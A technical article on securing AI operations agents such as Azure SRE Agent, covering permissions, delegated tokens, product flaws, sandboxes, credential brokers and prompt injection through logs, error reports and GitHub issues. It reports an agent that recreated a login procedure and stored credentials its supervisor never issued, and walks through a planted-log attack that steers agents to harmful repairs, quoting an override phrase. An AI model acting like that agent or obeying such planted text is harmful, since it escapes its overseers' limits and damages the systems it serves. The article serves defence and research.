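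Azure's Reader role lets the agent view a database's settings but not read its rows, so the agent cannot see customers' orders there. But the agent can also search the logs, where the shop's application copies delivery notes, and a role assignment on the database does not protect those copies. To protect them, the shop would have to stop logging the notes or restrict access to those logs.

#### Microsoft's two levels

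Azure SRE Agent simplifies the choice of roles. The customer selects resource groups and then chooses the Reader or Privileged level. If the customer selects no groups, the agent's identity starts with no permissions. At the Privileged level, Microsoft detects the types of resource in each group and adds contributor roles for them, such as Container App Contributor for a group with container apps.

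This is convenient, but the roles depend on what the group contains rather than what the agent has to do. The shop wants its agent to restart services, but a contributor role for a type of resource usually allows much more, including changes to settings and sometimes deletion.

Customers can give the identity extra roles at any time, but Microsoft says they can only remove its access to an entire resource group, not individual permissions. The shop would therefore do better to start at the Reader level and add one narrow role by hand. Azure lets customers define a role from individual operations, so this one could allow only restarting the web application.

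For read-only access to several groups, Microsoft suggests assigning Reader over the whole subscription. That saves work, but it also covers any groups created later. If the shop later puts its payroll system in the same subscription, the agent will be able to view that system's settings even though no one decided to allow it.

#### Why the right permissions are hard to predict

A backup program copies the same files every night, so an administrator can list its permissions in advance, but the permissions an operations agent needs depend on what has broken. The shop's agent needs query timings to find a missing database index. To find a faulty private DNS zone, it may need to read the settings of a network that another team manages, and without that access it might mistake the fault for a database problem.

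NIST asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. Broad access is a poor answer because, as Fisher and Galluzzo warn, agents try several routes to a goal and may use tools or data that nobody expected, which could lead them to delete a whole dataset. They add that an agent with strict limits may still gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential.

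Giving an agent broad read permission and narrow write permission is a reasonable compromise for most operations work. It makes a wrong diagnosis from missing information less likely and limits the agent's ability to cause an outage. The compromise is weaker where logs contain personal data or passwords, because the agent could leak what it reads.

Some newer standards let a company grant permissions more precisely. With Rich Authorization Requests, a program can request permission to restart one named application instead of general management access. Transaction Tokens carry details of the original request through a chain of programs, so each program can receive less authority than the one before it. AuthZEN gives applications a common way to query an external policy decision point. All three still need someone to write a policy that defines which requests are reasonable.

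### Borrowing an administrator's permissions

If the agent's own identity lacks permission for an operation, the agent can ask for on-behalf-of access. For example, if an engineer asks the shop's Reader-level agent to add capacity to the web application, the agent tries the command with its managed identity and Azure denies it. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the agent then explains the error and offers to rerun the command with a person's credentials.

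An administrator who agrees clicks "Grant permissions", which lends the agent their own authority. Entra ID exchanges the administrator's login for a token that lets the agent call Azure in their name, and Azure then checks the administrator's role assignments instead of the agent's. Microsoft labels the button "Approve action" when the agent already has the necessary permissions and only needs consent.

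Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can do this. They need a work or school account, because personal Microsoft accounts do not support the token exchange. The same rule applies when an alarm starts the agent and nobody is in the chat. A Reader-level agent can investigate the fault but has to wait for an administrator before repairing it.

The permission can last longer than one command. Microsoft's general documentation says the agent returns to its own identity after the operation. *Agent Permissions* adds that Microsoft encrypts the administrator's token and stores it with the approval record, and that during a "deep investigation" the agent reuses the token for every operation in that task. It does not reuse the token in other tasks or sessions.

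An administrator may therefore approve one visible command and have several later ones run with their permissions too. If the agent then reads a malicious log line, a resulting command could run with those same permissions. Other limits might still stop the command, but the administrator's role assignments would probably allow it.

With on-behalf-of access, the agent has no permanent permission to make changes, and each change is linked to a named person. But an administrator's token often permits far more than restarting a web application. For frequent, simple repairs, giving the agent a narrow role is probably safer than repeatedly using that token. Temporary on-behalf-of access is safer than a permanent role when the change is rare.

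### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory containing billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file entered its name as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler when an engineer without production rights asks it to restart a production service. If the agent has a role that allows the restart, Azure permits the request under the agent's identity and has no information that the engineer started it.

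The same problem affects reading. According to Microsoft, when the agent needs permission, it checks whether its managed identity has the required role and uses that identity if it does. Microsoft describes no check of the caller's own Azure permissions at this point. An engineer who cannot open the production logs might therefore get their contents by asking the agent to summarise them. Requiring approval for changes does not prevent this, because the agent reads without asking for approval.

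Microsoft limits what people can do with the agent by giving them one of four roles. These roles are separate from the agent's Reader and Privileged levels.

| Caller's role | What the caller can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Watch the agent's work | Cannot direct the agent |
| User | Chat with the agent | Cannot change its shared behaviour |
| Operator | Manage shared settings | Cannot approve high-privilege actions |
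| Administrator | Approve high-privilege actions or delegate that authority | Must do so explicitly |

#### Borrowing through memory and connectors

A caller can also use someone else's authority to influence a system without asking for a forbidden action. Suppose the shop's agent saves lessons from past incidents in a memory that everyone shares. An engineer who has no permission to change the production system tells the agent that the team always reopens public access when the order database is unreachable. Weeks later, an administrator asks the agent to fix such an outage. The agent uses the saved lesson to propose reopening public access, and the administrator approves the change.

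Connectors create a more direct route, because an engineer with no account on a service may be able to use it through the agent if the connector logs in with a shared account. Microsoft warns of the same danger in other shared configuration, including skills (saved instructions for particular tasks) and hooks (which run at set points in the agent's work).

Under Microsoft's rule, the environment may narrow a caller's authority, but the agent may never widen it. For example, an administrator whose session has no route to production cannot change production through that session. An engineer without production rights should not gain them through the agent's memory, a connector, a different tool or the agent's own identity.

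Microsoft applies the rule by using the caller's role to set up the environment before the model starts work. The role determines the agent's tools, the resources it can reach, the memories it can read or change, and the credentials it can use. The environment therefore enforces the rule, rather than relying on the model to distinguish engineers who may change production from those who may not.

The rule is right, but it is hard to apply fully. If it applied strictly to reading, the agent would have to check its answer against each caller's own right to see the underlying data. When an alarm triggers the agent, there is no caller whose authority can limit it, so the agent's managed identity and the approval rules have to set the limit. With separate memories, an engineer's session may also miss something useful that the agent learned while working for an administrator.

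### Outsiders could watch agent sessions

In April 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-32173, a flaw in Azure SRE Agent that let people outside an organisation watch its agent at work. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity and places it in the agent gateway's SignalR hub. SignalR is Microsoft's technology for sending live updates to connected programs, such as a chat window.

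The hub accepted valid tokens but did not make the last two checks in the earlier table, which confirm that the caller belongs to the customer's tenant and has a role on the agent. An outsider could get a token with an account at their own organisation and use it to connect to another company's agent.

Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave found the flaw. In a news report reposted by longform.social, he compares the agent to an assistant with access to a company's servers, logs, passwords and source code. A stranger from an unrelated company could "silently listen to every conversation that assistant has". The report's description of this access as possible "without valid credentials" is misleading, because the outsider's token was genuine but should not have given access to that customer's agent.

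At the shop, an outsider could have seen engineers' questions, the agent's answers and any log lines it quoted. A conversation about an outage might have revealed which database was exposed and how the shop planned to repair it. The severity score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to change data or interrupt the service, so the outsider could have watched the agent but not controlled it.

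The shop's network rules would not have helped, because the outsider connected from their own computer to Microsoft's hub and this traffic never entered the shop's virtual network. The shop could not have put the hub behind a private endpoint either, because Azure SRE Agent does not support private connections into the agent.

Role assignments did not block the outsider because the outsider never asked Azure for access to the shop's resources. The agent read the logs with its own valid permissions, and the hub then sent the results to the wrong person. Narrower roles would have reduced the data that could leak, but choosing Reader over Privileged would have made little difference because both let the agent search the logs.

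Stricter login rules at the shop, such as multi-factor authentication, would have failed for a similar reason. They apply to the shop's accounts, and the outsider used an account from another tenant.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but it made that assessment on 3 April, one day after the disclosure. The assessment is therefore weak evidence that nobody used the flaw earlier. A cautious customer would replace any password or key that had appeared in an agent session before the fix.

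#### Two more flaws in the same product

Microsoft disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-62830, in August. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 9.9 in *CVE-2026-62830* (2026). A missing authorisation check allowed an attacker with some access to gain more over a network. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the attacker needed only low privileges and that an official fix exists.

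It is unclear from the public description where the check was missing or whether the attacker needed an account with the affected customer. If an ordinary employee's account was enough, the flaw would have been a software version of the confused deputy, letting a colleague gain authority that the shop never gave them.

CVE-2026-69435 followed in October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-69435* (2026) classifies it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request of the attacker's choice. These flaws are a particular concern with managed identities because an attacker may be able to make the server request a token from its local token service. The entry does not establish whether that was possible here.

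| Flaw | Published in 2026 | Severity | Access the attacker needed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32173 | 2 April | 8.6 | None | Read data |
| CVE-2026-62830 | 6 August | 9.9 | Low privileges | Read data, change data and disrupt service |
| CVE-2026-69435 | 8 October | 9.6 | Low privileges | Read and change data |

Microsoft also fixed a flaw with a CVSS score of 10.0 in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and had seen no exploitation of it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026). Customers cannot repair flaws like these themselves, but they can limit the damage by giving a hosted agent access to fewer resources and keeping secrets out of the data it reads.

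### Attestation

A valid token identifies the account making a request, but it does not prove that the software using the account is behaving properly. Attestation can provide further evidence. In its traditional form, a trusted component examines the software on a machine and signs a record of what is running, and another system checks that record before trusting the machine.

This would help the shop detect a modified copy of its agent, but not prompt injection, because a malicious log line changes what the model reads without changing the agent's software.

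Li and colleagues therefore propose behavioural attestation, which produces signed evidence of what an agent has done. Their system, AEGIS, signs a profile of the agent's permitted behaviour, including a limit on how much data it may send. AEGIS ties the profile to one computing job so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive profile. A monitor in the operating system records which files the agent opens, where it connects and which programs it starts. Every second, the monitor signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.

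The verifier compares the evidence with the profile. AEGIS slows the agent down after a minor violation and cuts off its access to shared files after a moderate one. For more serious violations, it pauses the job or ends it and revokes the agent's credentials.

Li and colleagues ran each of their four attacks three times on real hardware. AEGIS detected every attack in about half a second. The median amount of data that left before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is a tiny part of a scientific dataset, but many passwords and API keys fit in 50 bytes. An operations agent that can read secrets therefore needs a control that blocks transfers before they start.

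In a controlled test on the same kinds of attack, strict sandboxing, file auditing and a conventional tool for detecting data leaks each found only two of the four. AEGIS missed one attack when Li and colleagues removed any one of its four specialised checks, not just the list of known attack patterns. It raised no false alarms during 42 harmless actions, which is encouraging, but 42 actions are too few to predict how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

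The shop could not install this kind of monitor under Azure SRE Agent, because the agent runs on Microsoft's machines. A company that hosts its own agent could install one, but it would still have to trust the operating system and write a good profile.

### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is planning a project to show how companies can apply identity standards to agents. In its concept paper, the NCCoE asks whether an agent should have a lasting identity or a new one for each task, and how a company should issue and revoke the agent's keys. It also asks how a person can delegate authority to an agent, and how a log can link the agent's action to the person who authorised it.

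One of NIST's questions about the confused deputy problem is how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. Checking each source separately may not be enough, because two harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined.

NIST suggests three possible uses for the demonstration: office work, security analysis, and software development and deployment. The third is closest to the shop's situation and would examine how permissions work in automated deployment pipelines that use AI agents. The project would cover agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use, but not agents from untrusted outside sources.

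NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the proposal, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A separate NIST inquiry into agent security also drew comments on identity. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found broad agreement that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Companies including Okta and Cloudflare wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and very fast revocation.

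NIST has not yet produced the practical guide it intends to publish. In November 2026, Galluzzo still described the demonstration as planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the concept paper used "AI". NCCoE has published a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub, and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis.

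## Sandboxes and credentials the agent never holds

A managed identity removes the need to store a password, but any code on the same virtual machine can request the identity's tokens, according to Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM*. An operations agent writes and runs code. If that code runs on the machine that has the agent's credentials, it can use all of the agent's permissions, even if a malicious log line led the model to write it.

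### When everything shares one machine

Azure SRE Agent originally ran its tools and the model's code on the same machine as the supervising software, which fetches credentials, sets up tools and applies policy. Microsoft took this layout from coding assistants, which usually run while a programmer is watching, but an alarm may start an operations agent at night when nobody is.

The layout failed in an early test, in which the agent had to open a pull request, a proposed code change for other people to review. Its short-lived GitHub token expired, and the supervising software was supposed to supply a new one. Instead, the agent, which could read that software's source code, recreated the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials to disk for reuse. The supervising software had neither issued nor limited these credentials.

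A person approved that login, but it didn't help, presumably because the request looked like any other login prompt. A stricter check on the same machine would also have been unreliable, because the agent could have changed, stopped or bypassed the checking program.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare. It reports that an audit of the existing agents before the redesign found credentials in startup scripts, workspace files and settings files that any user of the machine could read.

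### A separate machine for commands

Microsoft's solution splits the system in two. The model's reasoning and the supervising software stay in a trusted runtime. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a small virtual machine dedicated to that agent.

If the shop's agent needs to count the failed orders in a log file, the runtime sends the command to the sandbox as a structured request. The sandbox starts a process, runs the command, returns the text output and ends the process. The agent can inspect files and start programs inside the sandbox, but it cannot access the supervising software's files. If the same GitHub token expired today, the agent would find no login code to copy.

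The interface protects the supervising software but not the model's judgement. The model still reads whatever text comes back, including a malicious delivery note in the log file. The split limits what the agent can do after reading it.

#### Why a virtual machine

Microsoft wanted each agent to have its own kernel, behind a boundary that the hardware helps to enforce, because nobody can predict what code a model will write. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to memory, disks and the network. A container, the more familiar choice, packages a program with its own files and processes but shares a kernel with everything else on the host, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape from one container and reach the others.

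Virtual machines used to be too slow for this, since an engineer in a chat window won't wait a minute for one to start. Microsoft's agent uses Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, whose virtual machines start in under a second, according to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot's cloud sandboxes and Microsoft's hosted agents use the same infrastructure. Sharing it means more people test the boundary, but a flaw in that boundary would affect all of these products.

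#### What stays in the sandbox

Microsoft's descriptions are inconsistent about what persists between tool calls. In its June 2026 documentation, Microsoft says that each tool call gets a fresh process and cannot see another call's environment. But its *Security Overview* describes sessions in which files and environment persist across all the calls in one conversation.

The second description matters more to a defender because a harmful script that the shop's agent runs early in an investigation could leave behind a file that affects a later command. Starting a new conversation gives the agent a new session, so it is a sensible precaution after anything suspicious.

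### One code push through the broker

Tools in the sandbox still have to log in to other systems. If a GitHub token were stored in the sandbox, every script and package there could read it, so Microsoft's credential broker adds the token outside the sandbox.

Suppose the shop's agent has traced slow orders to a missing database index. It has written a fix and now has to push it to a branch, a separate line of changes in the shop's code repository:

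1. The runtime tells the sandbox to run the push command.
2. Git, the program that transfers the code, asks for a credential in its normal way. It receives a handle, a string that means nothing to GitHub.
3. Git sends its request with the handle attached. The request has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy checks that the handle matches this tool call, destination and operation, and that nobody has used it before.
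5. If all four checks pass, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived GitHub credential and forwards the request.
6. GitHub accepts the code. The result goes back to the sandbox, and the handle stops working.

Git needs no changes for this, and neither do the command-line tools for Azure and Kubernetes.

Now suppose that a harmful package in the sandbox copies the handle. If the package manages to send it to the attacker's computer, the attacker has a string that GitHub will reject. Using it from inside the sandbox fails as well:

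| Check | What the handle allows | What the package tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | The push in progress | Uses the handle after the push has ended | Refused |
| Destination | The shop's repository | Pushes customer data to the attacker's repository | Refused |
| Scope | Writing to one branch | Changes the repository's settings | Refused |
| Single use | One request | Repeats the request that Git has just made | Refused |

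The package could still alter the fix before Git sends it. The proxy would still add the credential, because the push would go to the right repository and branch with an unused handle. A code reviewer would have to notice the change.

#### When the attacker brings a credential

These checks protect the shop's credentials, but an attacker can supply their own. They could include a token for their own GitHub account in a malicious instruction to upload customer data there. The upload needs no handle, so only the outbound rules can stop it.

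Teams that build their own agents on the sandbox platform can use its rules to control outgoing requests. Microsoft's *Control egress* explains that a rule can match a request's host, path and method, and can add, replace or remove its headers, which usually carry credentials. A team could allow only its own repository's path and remove any credential that the sandbox sends to GitHub. Microsoft's sample rule is much looser and allows every GitHub subdomain.

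The proxy can apply these rules only if it can read encrypted traffic. Full inspection allows this and also blocks most non-web traffic. Azure DNS is an exception, so a team should test whether data can leave through DNS lookups, as researchers found it could in the AWS sandbox. Partial inspection does not support rules that deny requests. With inspection off, traffic bypasses the outbound policy.

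A team can also have its own service decide whether to allow each outbound request. Microsoft's *Make dynamic egress decisions with a webhook* describes an option to cache these decisions so that the proxy does not have to call the service every time. A team that wants single-use approvals would have to leave caching off, since a cached approval lets later requests through without a new decision.

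### Other places to keep the secret

Other suppliers use similar brokers. *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a feature Cloudflare added in April 2026 that attaches credentials after a request leaves the sandbox. Vercel offers the same and claims that even with a compromised agent "there's nothing to exfiltrate". That is true of the credentials kept outside the sandbox, but Vercel also lets customers combine the feature with open internet access, in which case a compromised agent could send out any customer records it had read.

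*Caging the Agents* places the broker in a second container next to the agent's. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but cannot read the keys. The broker also limits how often the agent can make requests, where it can connect and how much data each request can carry. The size limit would slow a large data theft but would not stop an attacker from sending out a single password.

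*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs on Kubernetes and starts a separate instance of the agent for each conversation. In each instance, the agent's main process and each MCP server run in their own containers, which share a local network connection but not files or processes. The platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually an MCP server's.

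Each agent instance also receives a certificate when it starts. Other services check the certificate during connection setup, before any application code runs, and a policy lists which services the agent may reach. By default, Agyn stops an agent after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity. The agent's files remain for the next session, so a harmful file could remain too.

| Design | Where the real credential is | What an attacker gets from a compromised tool |
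|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, August 2026 | Outside the sandbox | A handle for one request |
| *Caging the Agents* | In a container next to the agent's | Use of the broker, within its limits |
| Benkovich and Valkov | In the container of the tool that needs it | That tool's own secrets |

Microsoft's design protects a credential better when the tool that uses it is compromised, but Agyn is better at separating tools from each other. Microsoft runs local MCP servers in the same sandbox as the model's code, so a compromised server may be able to read another tool's files. A company that hosts its own agent could combine the two designs by giving each tool a separate container and a handle instead of the credential itself.

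Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials from Agyn, but they report no attack tests. Their evidence is their own feature table, in which Agyn is the only platform with all seven features. They also let whoever runs the platform choose how strong the isolation is, so a careless operator could end up with ordinary containers on a shared kernel.

Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a page of product announcements, describes a later, simpler design for a debugging assistant, which Microsoft previewed in November 2026. The engineer's credentials stay in the browser, and the assistant works with the engineer's own Azure permissions. This removes the confused deputy problem for Azure data, because the engineer sees only what they could already see. The assistant cannot change anything, and Microsoft deletes its sandbox when the session ends. The design would not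 suit an agent that has to respond to alarms when nobody is at a browser.

### What the tests measured

Microsoft's account of its broker contains no test results. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements, which come from Corvic AI employees testing their own company's broker.

They ran code in a sandbox that could use one outside service through the broker, and looked for the credential where a thief would, including the sandbox's environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files, and the request's headers before it left the sandbox. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, to check whether the broker attached the credential to the wrong request. They found no credential in any of these places. A request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that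 the broker was working and the sandbox had a network connection.

All 16 checks had the expected security result. However, a separate connection to an economic data service failed because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it in the URL. No secret leaked, but in an outage a fault like this could leave an agent without the evidence it needs, and an engineer might be tempted to fix it by pasting in the key.

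Sixteen checks are a small test, and nobody in it was attacking the broker. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirected requests or a permitted service that had itself been compromised. They did estimate how much a broker helps against different threats, by multiplying a score for likelihood by a score for impact:

| Threat | Score without a broker | Score with a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
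| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Material the agent reads contains a prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

These are the researchers' judgements, but the order is plausible. A broker hides the credential from the agent but does little about excessive permissions.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a broker for agents that delegate tasks to other agents. For each delegation, the broker issues a short-lived token with no more permissions than the delegating agent has. The prototype is about 160 lines of code and doesn't use a model to make decisions. It blocked all four attacks in the test, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent, while all four succeeded against an ordinary setup. The design targets those four attacks, so the test shows that it works as intended but provides little evidence about other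 attacks. A hijacked agent can still do anything its own token allows.

### Is credential theft "structurally impossible"?

Microsoft's June 2026 documentation is unclear about whether tool code has access to tokens. Microsoft writes that its identity service issues a short-lived token "to the tool process", but further down the same page it says that tool code never handles tokens directly. If the first statement is literally true, a harmful package inside that process could copy the token.

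The token in the first passage may be the handle under another name, since the June page also lists a single-use token for each tool call. That would fit Microsoft's August account. But the page also lists managed identity tokens that last about an hour and mentions storage volumes that provide "credential access". The August design is good, but the documentation is too inconsistent to support the word "impossible".

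Teams that build their own agent on the same sandbox platform need to take more care because its defaults are less strict. According to Microsoft's *Identity*, every sandbox can by default obtain tokens for all the managed identities in its group. Each token request must include a secret header value, which helps against an outsider who tricks a server into making the request, but not against code in the sandbox, which can read the value. Microsoft lets customers turn this access off for sandboxes that run untrusted code, and it should clearly be off for an agent's sandbox. The platform can also place secrets in a sandbox as environment variables, which defeats the purpose of the broker.

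### Secrets that arrive as data

A broker controls the credentials that tools use to log in, but not the passwords and keys that appear in the material the agent reads.

Microsoft's agent found a credential that someone had left in a customer's code repository. The agent repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Nobody replacing old credentials would think to look in either place. The credential also spread to sub-agents, which take on part of the agent's work.

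This is likely to happen again, because secrets in code are common. The security company GitGuardian detected nearly 24 million in public GitHub commits during 2024, according to a count cited by Kenney and colleagues. Some were probably false matches or no longer worked. Still, an agent that reads a company's repositories, settings and logs all day will eventually find one that works.

What the agent reads can also be stored longer than customers expect. In June, Microsoft said in its documentation that the agent never writes raw query results to permanent storage. *Security Overview* adds that saved conversations, which remain until someone deletes them, may include excerpts of those results. If an excerpt includes a log line with a password, the password stays in the conversation history.

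Microsoft's answer is to scrub secrets from tool output before it reaches the model. In August 2026, it was only testing this internally, and in November it still referred customers to the August description of its security approach. Scrubbing will miss some secrets, because software can recognise a GitHub token by its format but may not recognise a password that looks like an ordinary word.

For now, the shop should assume that its agent will retain any secret it reads. It can scan its repositories and logs for secrets before connecting the agent. If the agent still finds one, the shop has to replace it first, then delete the copies in conversations and memory.

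### Authorised requests that do harm

If the shop's agent misreads its evidence and tries to restart a healthy service, the broker still adds the credential. The request goes to the right destination, specifies a permitted operation and carries an unused handle, and nothing in it shows that the diagnosis was wrong.

In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, told Zorz (2026) that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority instead of removing it. A proxy that adds credentials to any request is a confused deputy, and one that uses the same credential for several agents makes them indistinguishable in the logs. Thakker also warned that a vault on the agent's own machine only moves the secret.

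A broker is therefore a valuable target. Kenney and colleagues recall that in June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets it stored for customers' applications and advised those affected to replace them. A company that puts all its agents' credentials behind one broker needs a quick way to replace them all.

### Packages that turn harmful

An attacker who compromises a popular software package can get code into the sandbox without writing malicious instructions for the model. Because the package runs alongside the agent's tools, it can read the session's files and change the tools' output, so the agent might diagnose a fault that does not exist. The sandbox should contain no long-lived credentials, and a strict outbound rule limits where the package can send data.

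Microsoft is inconsistent about which packages can be installed in the sandbox. Its August account says the agent can install packages there, but its June documentation says the sandbox has more than 700 Python packages and does not allow arbitrary installation. According to Microsoft's networking documentation, administrators can add packages by name and may specify a version. Specifying a version is worthwhile because otherwise a new and possibly compromised release could be installed without anyone choosing it.

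Microsoft noted in June that configuring a package automatically adds its hosts to the allowlist for traffic that bypasses the customer's network. If the shop installs a package in advance to avoid opening a route to its registry, it could therefore open that route anyway. An engineer should check the outbound rules after adding a package.

### Tool servers that change after approval

Microsoft found that an MCP server could add capabilities after a customer had connected it, without the customer installing anything new, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change. For example, a server approved for reading tickets might later offer a tool that deletes them. Microsoft says it has closed this gap in its product but does not explain how.

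A company that runs its own agent could save a copy of the server's tool list and descriptions when it approves the server, compare the current version with that copy at each connection, and stop if anything differs. This would also catch some cases of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions for the model. Kenney and colleagues cite research that found this attack practical against real servers. The comparison would miss a change in what a tool does if its description stayed the same.

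The sandbox offers less protection when an MCP server runs on someone else's machine. For example, Atlassian, which makes tools for tracking work and sharing documents, hosts an MCP server with at least 46 tools. Microsoft's guide to connecting its agent to that server recommends logging in with a personal API token and links to a page that selects every available permission in advance, with the option to choose fewer.

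Those permissions include writing to and administering code repositories in Bitbucket, Atlassian's code hosting service. The server's official tool list did not include Bitbucket tools when Microsoft wrote the guide, but Microsoft said support might come later. The sample configuration gives the agent access to every tool the server provides. If Atlassian adds Bitbucket tools, an agent that someone connected to read tickets could also change code, using a token the company has already approved.

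The shop can avoid this by creating the token with permission only to read tickets. Atlassian would then refuse a Bitbucket request even if the server later added a tool for making one.

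## Malicious instructions in logs, tickets and code

A narrow token limits the damage a hijacked agent can do but does not prevent the hijacking. Operations agents are easy to hijack because outsiders can write to much of the data they read. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about telemetry (a system's logs, measurements and records of requests).

### How outsiders reach the agent

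Error logs are the simplest route. When a program fails on something a user typed, it usually records the input so that an engineer can reproduce the fault. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) notes that an attacker therefore needs no permissions in the company's cloud account. At the shop, a customer only has to enter something that the order form can't process.

Attackers can also plant instructions through error-tracking services such as Sentry. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key for sending it error reports, which anyone can copy from the page's source code. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* reports that 2,388 organisations were exposed to false reports, and that more than 100 agents acted on such reports in controlled tests. The attacker makes the instructions look like Sentry's own repair advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking”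 Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Sentry's MCP server only delivered the text, and the agent ran the command it contained using command-line access it already had.

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrated an issue that led GitHub's Copilot agent to insert a backdoor into a project's code once a maintainer assigned the issue to it. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had seen injection attempts in public repositories. The danger is greatest when an outside contribution starts the agent before anyone has looked at the contribution. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests this setup in live GitHub workflows instead of simulating the agent's tools.

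An operations agent can't ignore the error log the way a web-browsing assistant can avoid unfamiliar sites, because the evidence it needs is often in the log.

### From a web request to a false diagnosis

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed how an outsider can plant a false repair in an agent's evidence. AIOps is short for AI for IT operations. Against the online shop, their attack would take these steps:

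1. The attacker requests a product that does not exist. In place of the product number, the request contains a sentence that blames the shop's errors on outdated web server software and recommends an upgrade from the attacker's own download site.
2. The application can't find the product, so it writes an error to the log and includes the sentence.
3. The attacker sends many more bad requests. The number of errors rises and sets off an alarm, which starts the agent.
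4. The agent reads the measurements, which show a real increase in errors, and searches the log for a cause.
5. The agent finds the sentence. It reports outdated software as the cause and the upgrade as the repair.

If the agent or an engineer applies the repair, the shop installs the attacker's software.

The attacker doesn't need to know which inputs the application logs. The researchers' tool finds the application's public pages and tries the planted text in every input it can safely change, including details that browsers send automatically. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text.

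The attacker's planted sentence supplies the cause and repair that the agent is looking for, without ordering it to abandon its task. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, because the agent takes an easy route to apparent success. For comparison, they tried ten standard injections, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", on the setup that was easiest to attack. None of them worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of the runs.

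In one example, the agent made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and adding it to the report. An engineer who checked the version would have found it correct.

### The AIOps experiments

Pasquini and colleagues attacked three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They used two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in 90 percent of the 180 runs.

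| Part of the setup | Option | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| Application | Online shop | 92% |
| Application | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| Model | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Install an older, vulnerable version | 93% |
| Harmful repair | Add the attacker's package source | 88% |
| Harmful repair | Weaken a security setting | 88% |

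The hotel system was the hardest to attack because outsiders could influence only its records of web addresses. Encoding replaced spaces and punctuation in those records, which often made the planted sentence unreadable. Planted suggestions to return to an older version worked best, probably because that is a normal response to an outage.

The attack also worked without an alarm. During routine checks for problems, the agent adopted the false repair in 11 of 15 runs, even with the more resistant model and agent design.

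The researchers counted a run as a success if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker intended, so the 90 percent figure does not measure how often an engineer would have approved it. The applications also had no real fault, so the agent had no true explanation to find instead of the planted one. This is only slightly reassuring, because a real attacker can also attack when nothing else is wrong.

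GPT-4.1 was more resistant than GPT-4o, and newer models may do better still. But an attacker can keep trying, so even a much lower success rate would be dangerous for an agent that can change production.

### How well models resist

In a separate experiment in April 2026, Shah planted instructions in logs and other operational records stored in AWS. Shah gave each of 32 attacks and 10 harmless records to eight models five times. The models could issue commands, which the test system intercepted instead of running.

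The second and third columns below give the share of attack runs in which the first dangerous command was exactly the one the attacker had planted. The last column gives the share of harmless runs in which the model issued any dangerous command.

| Model | Allowed to make repairs | Told only to report | Dangerous command on harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
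| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
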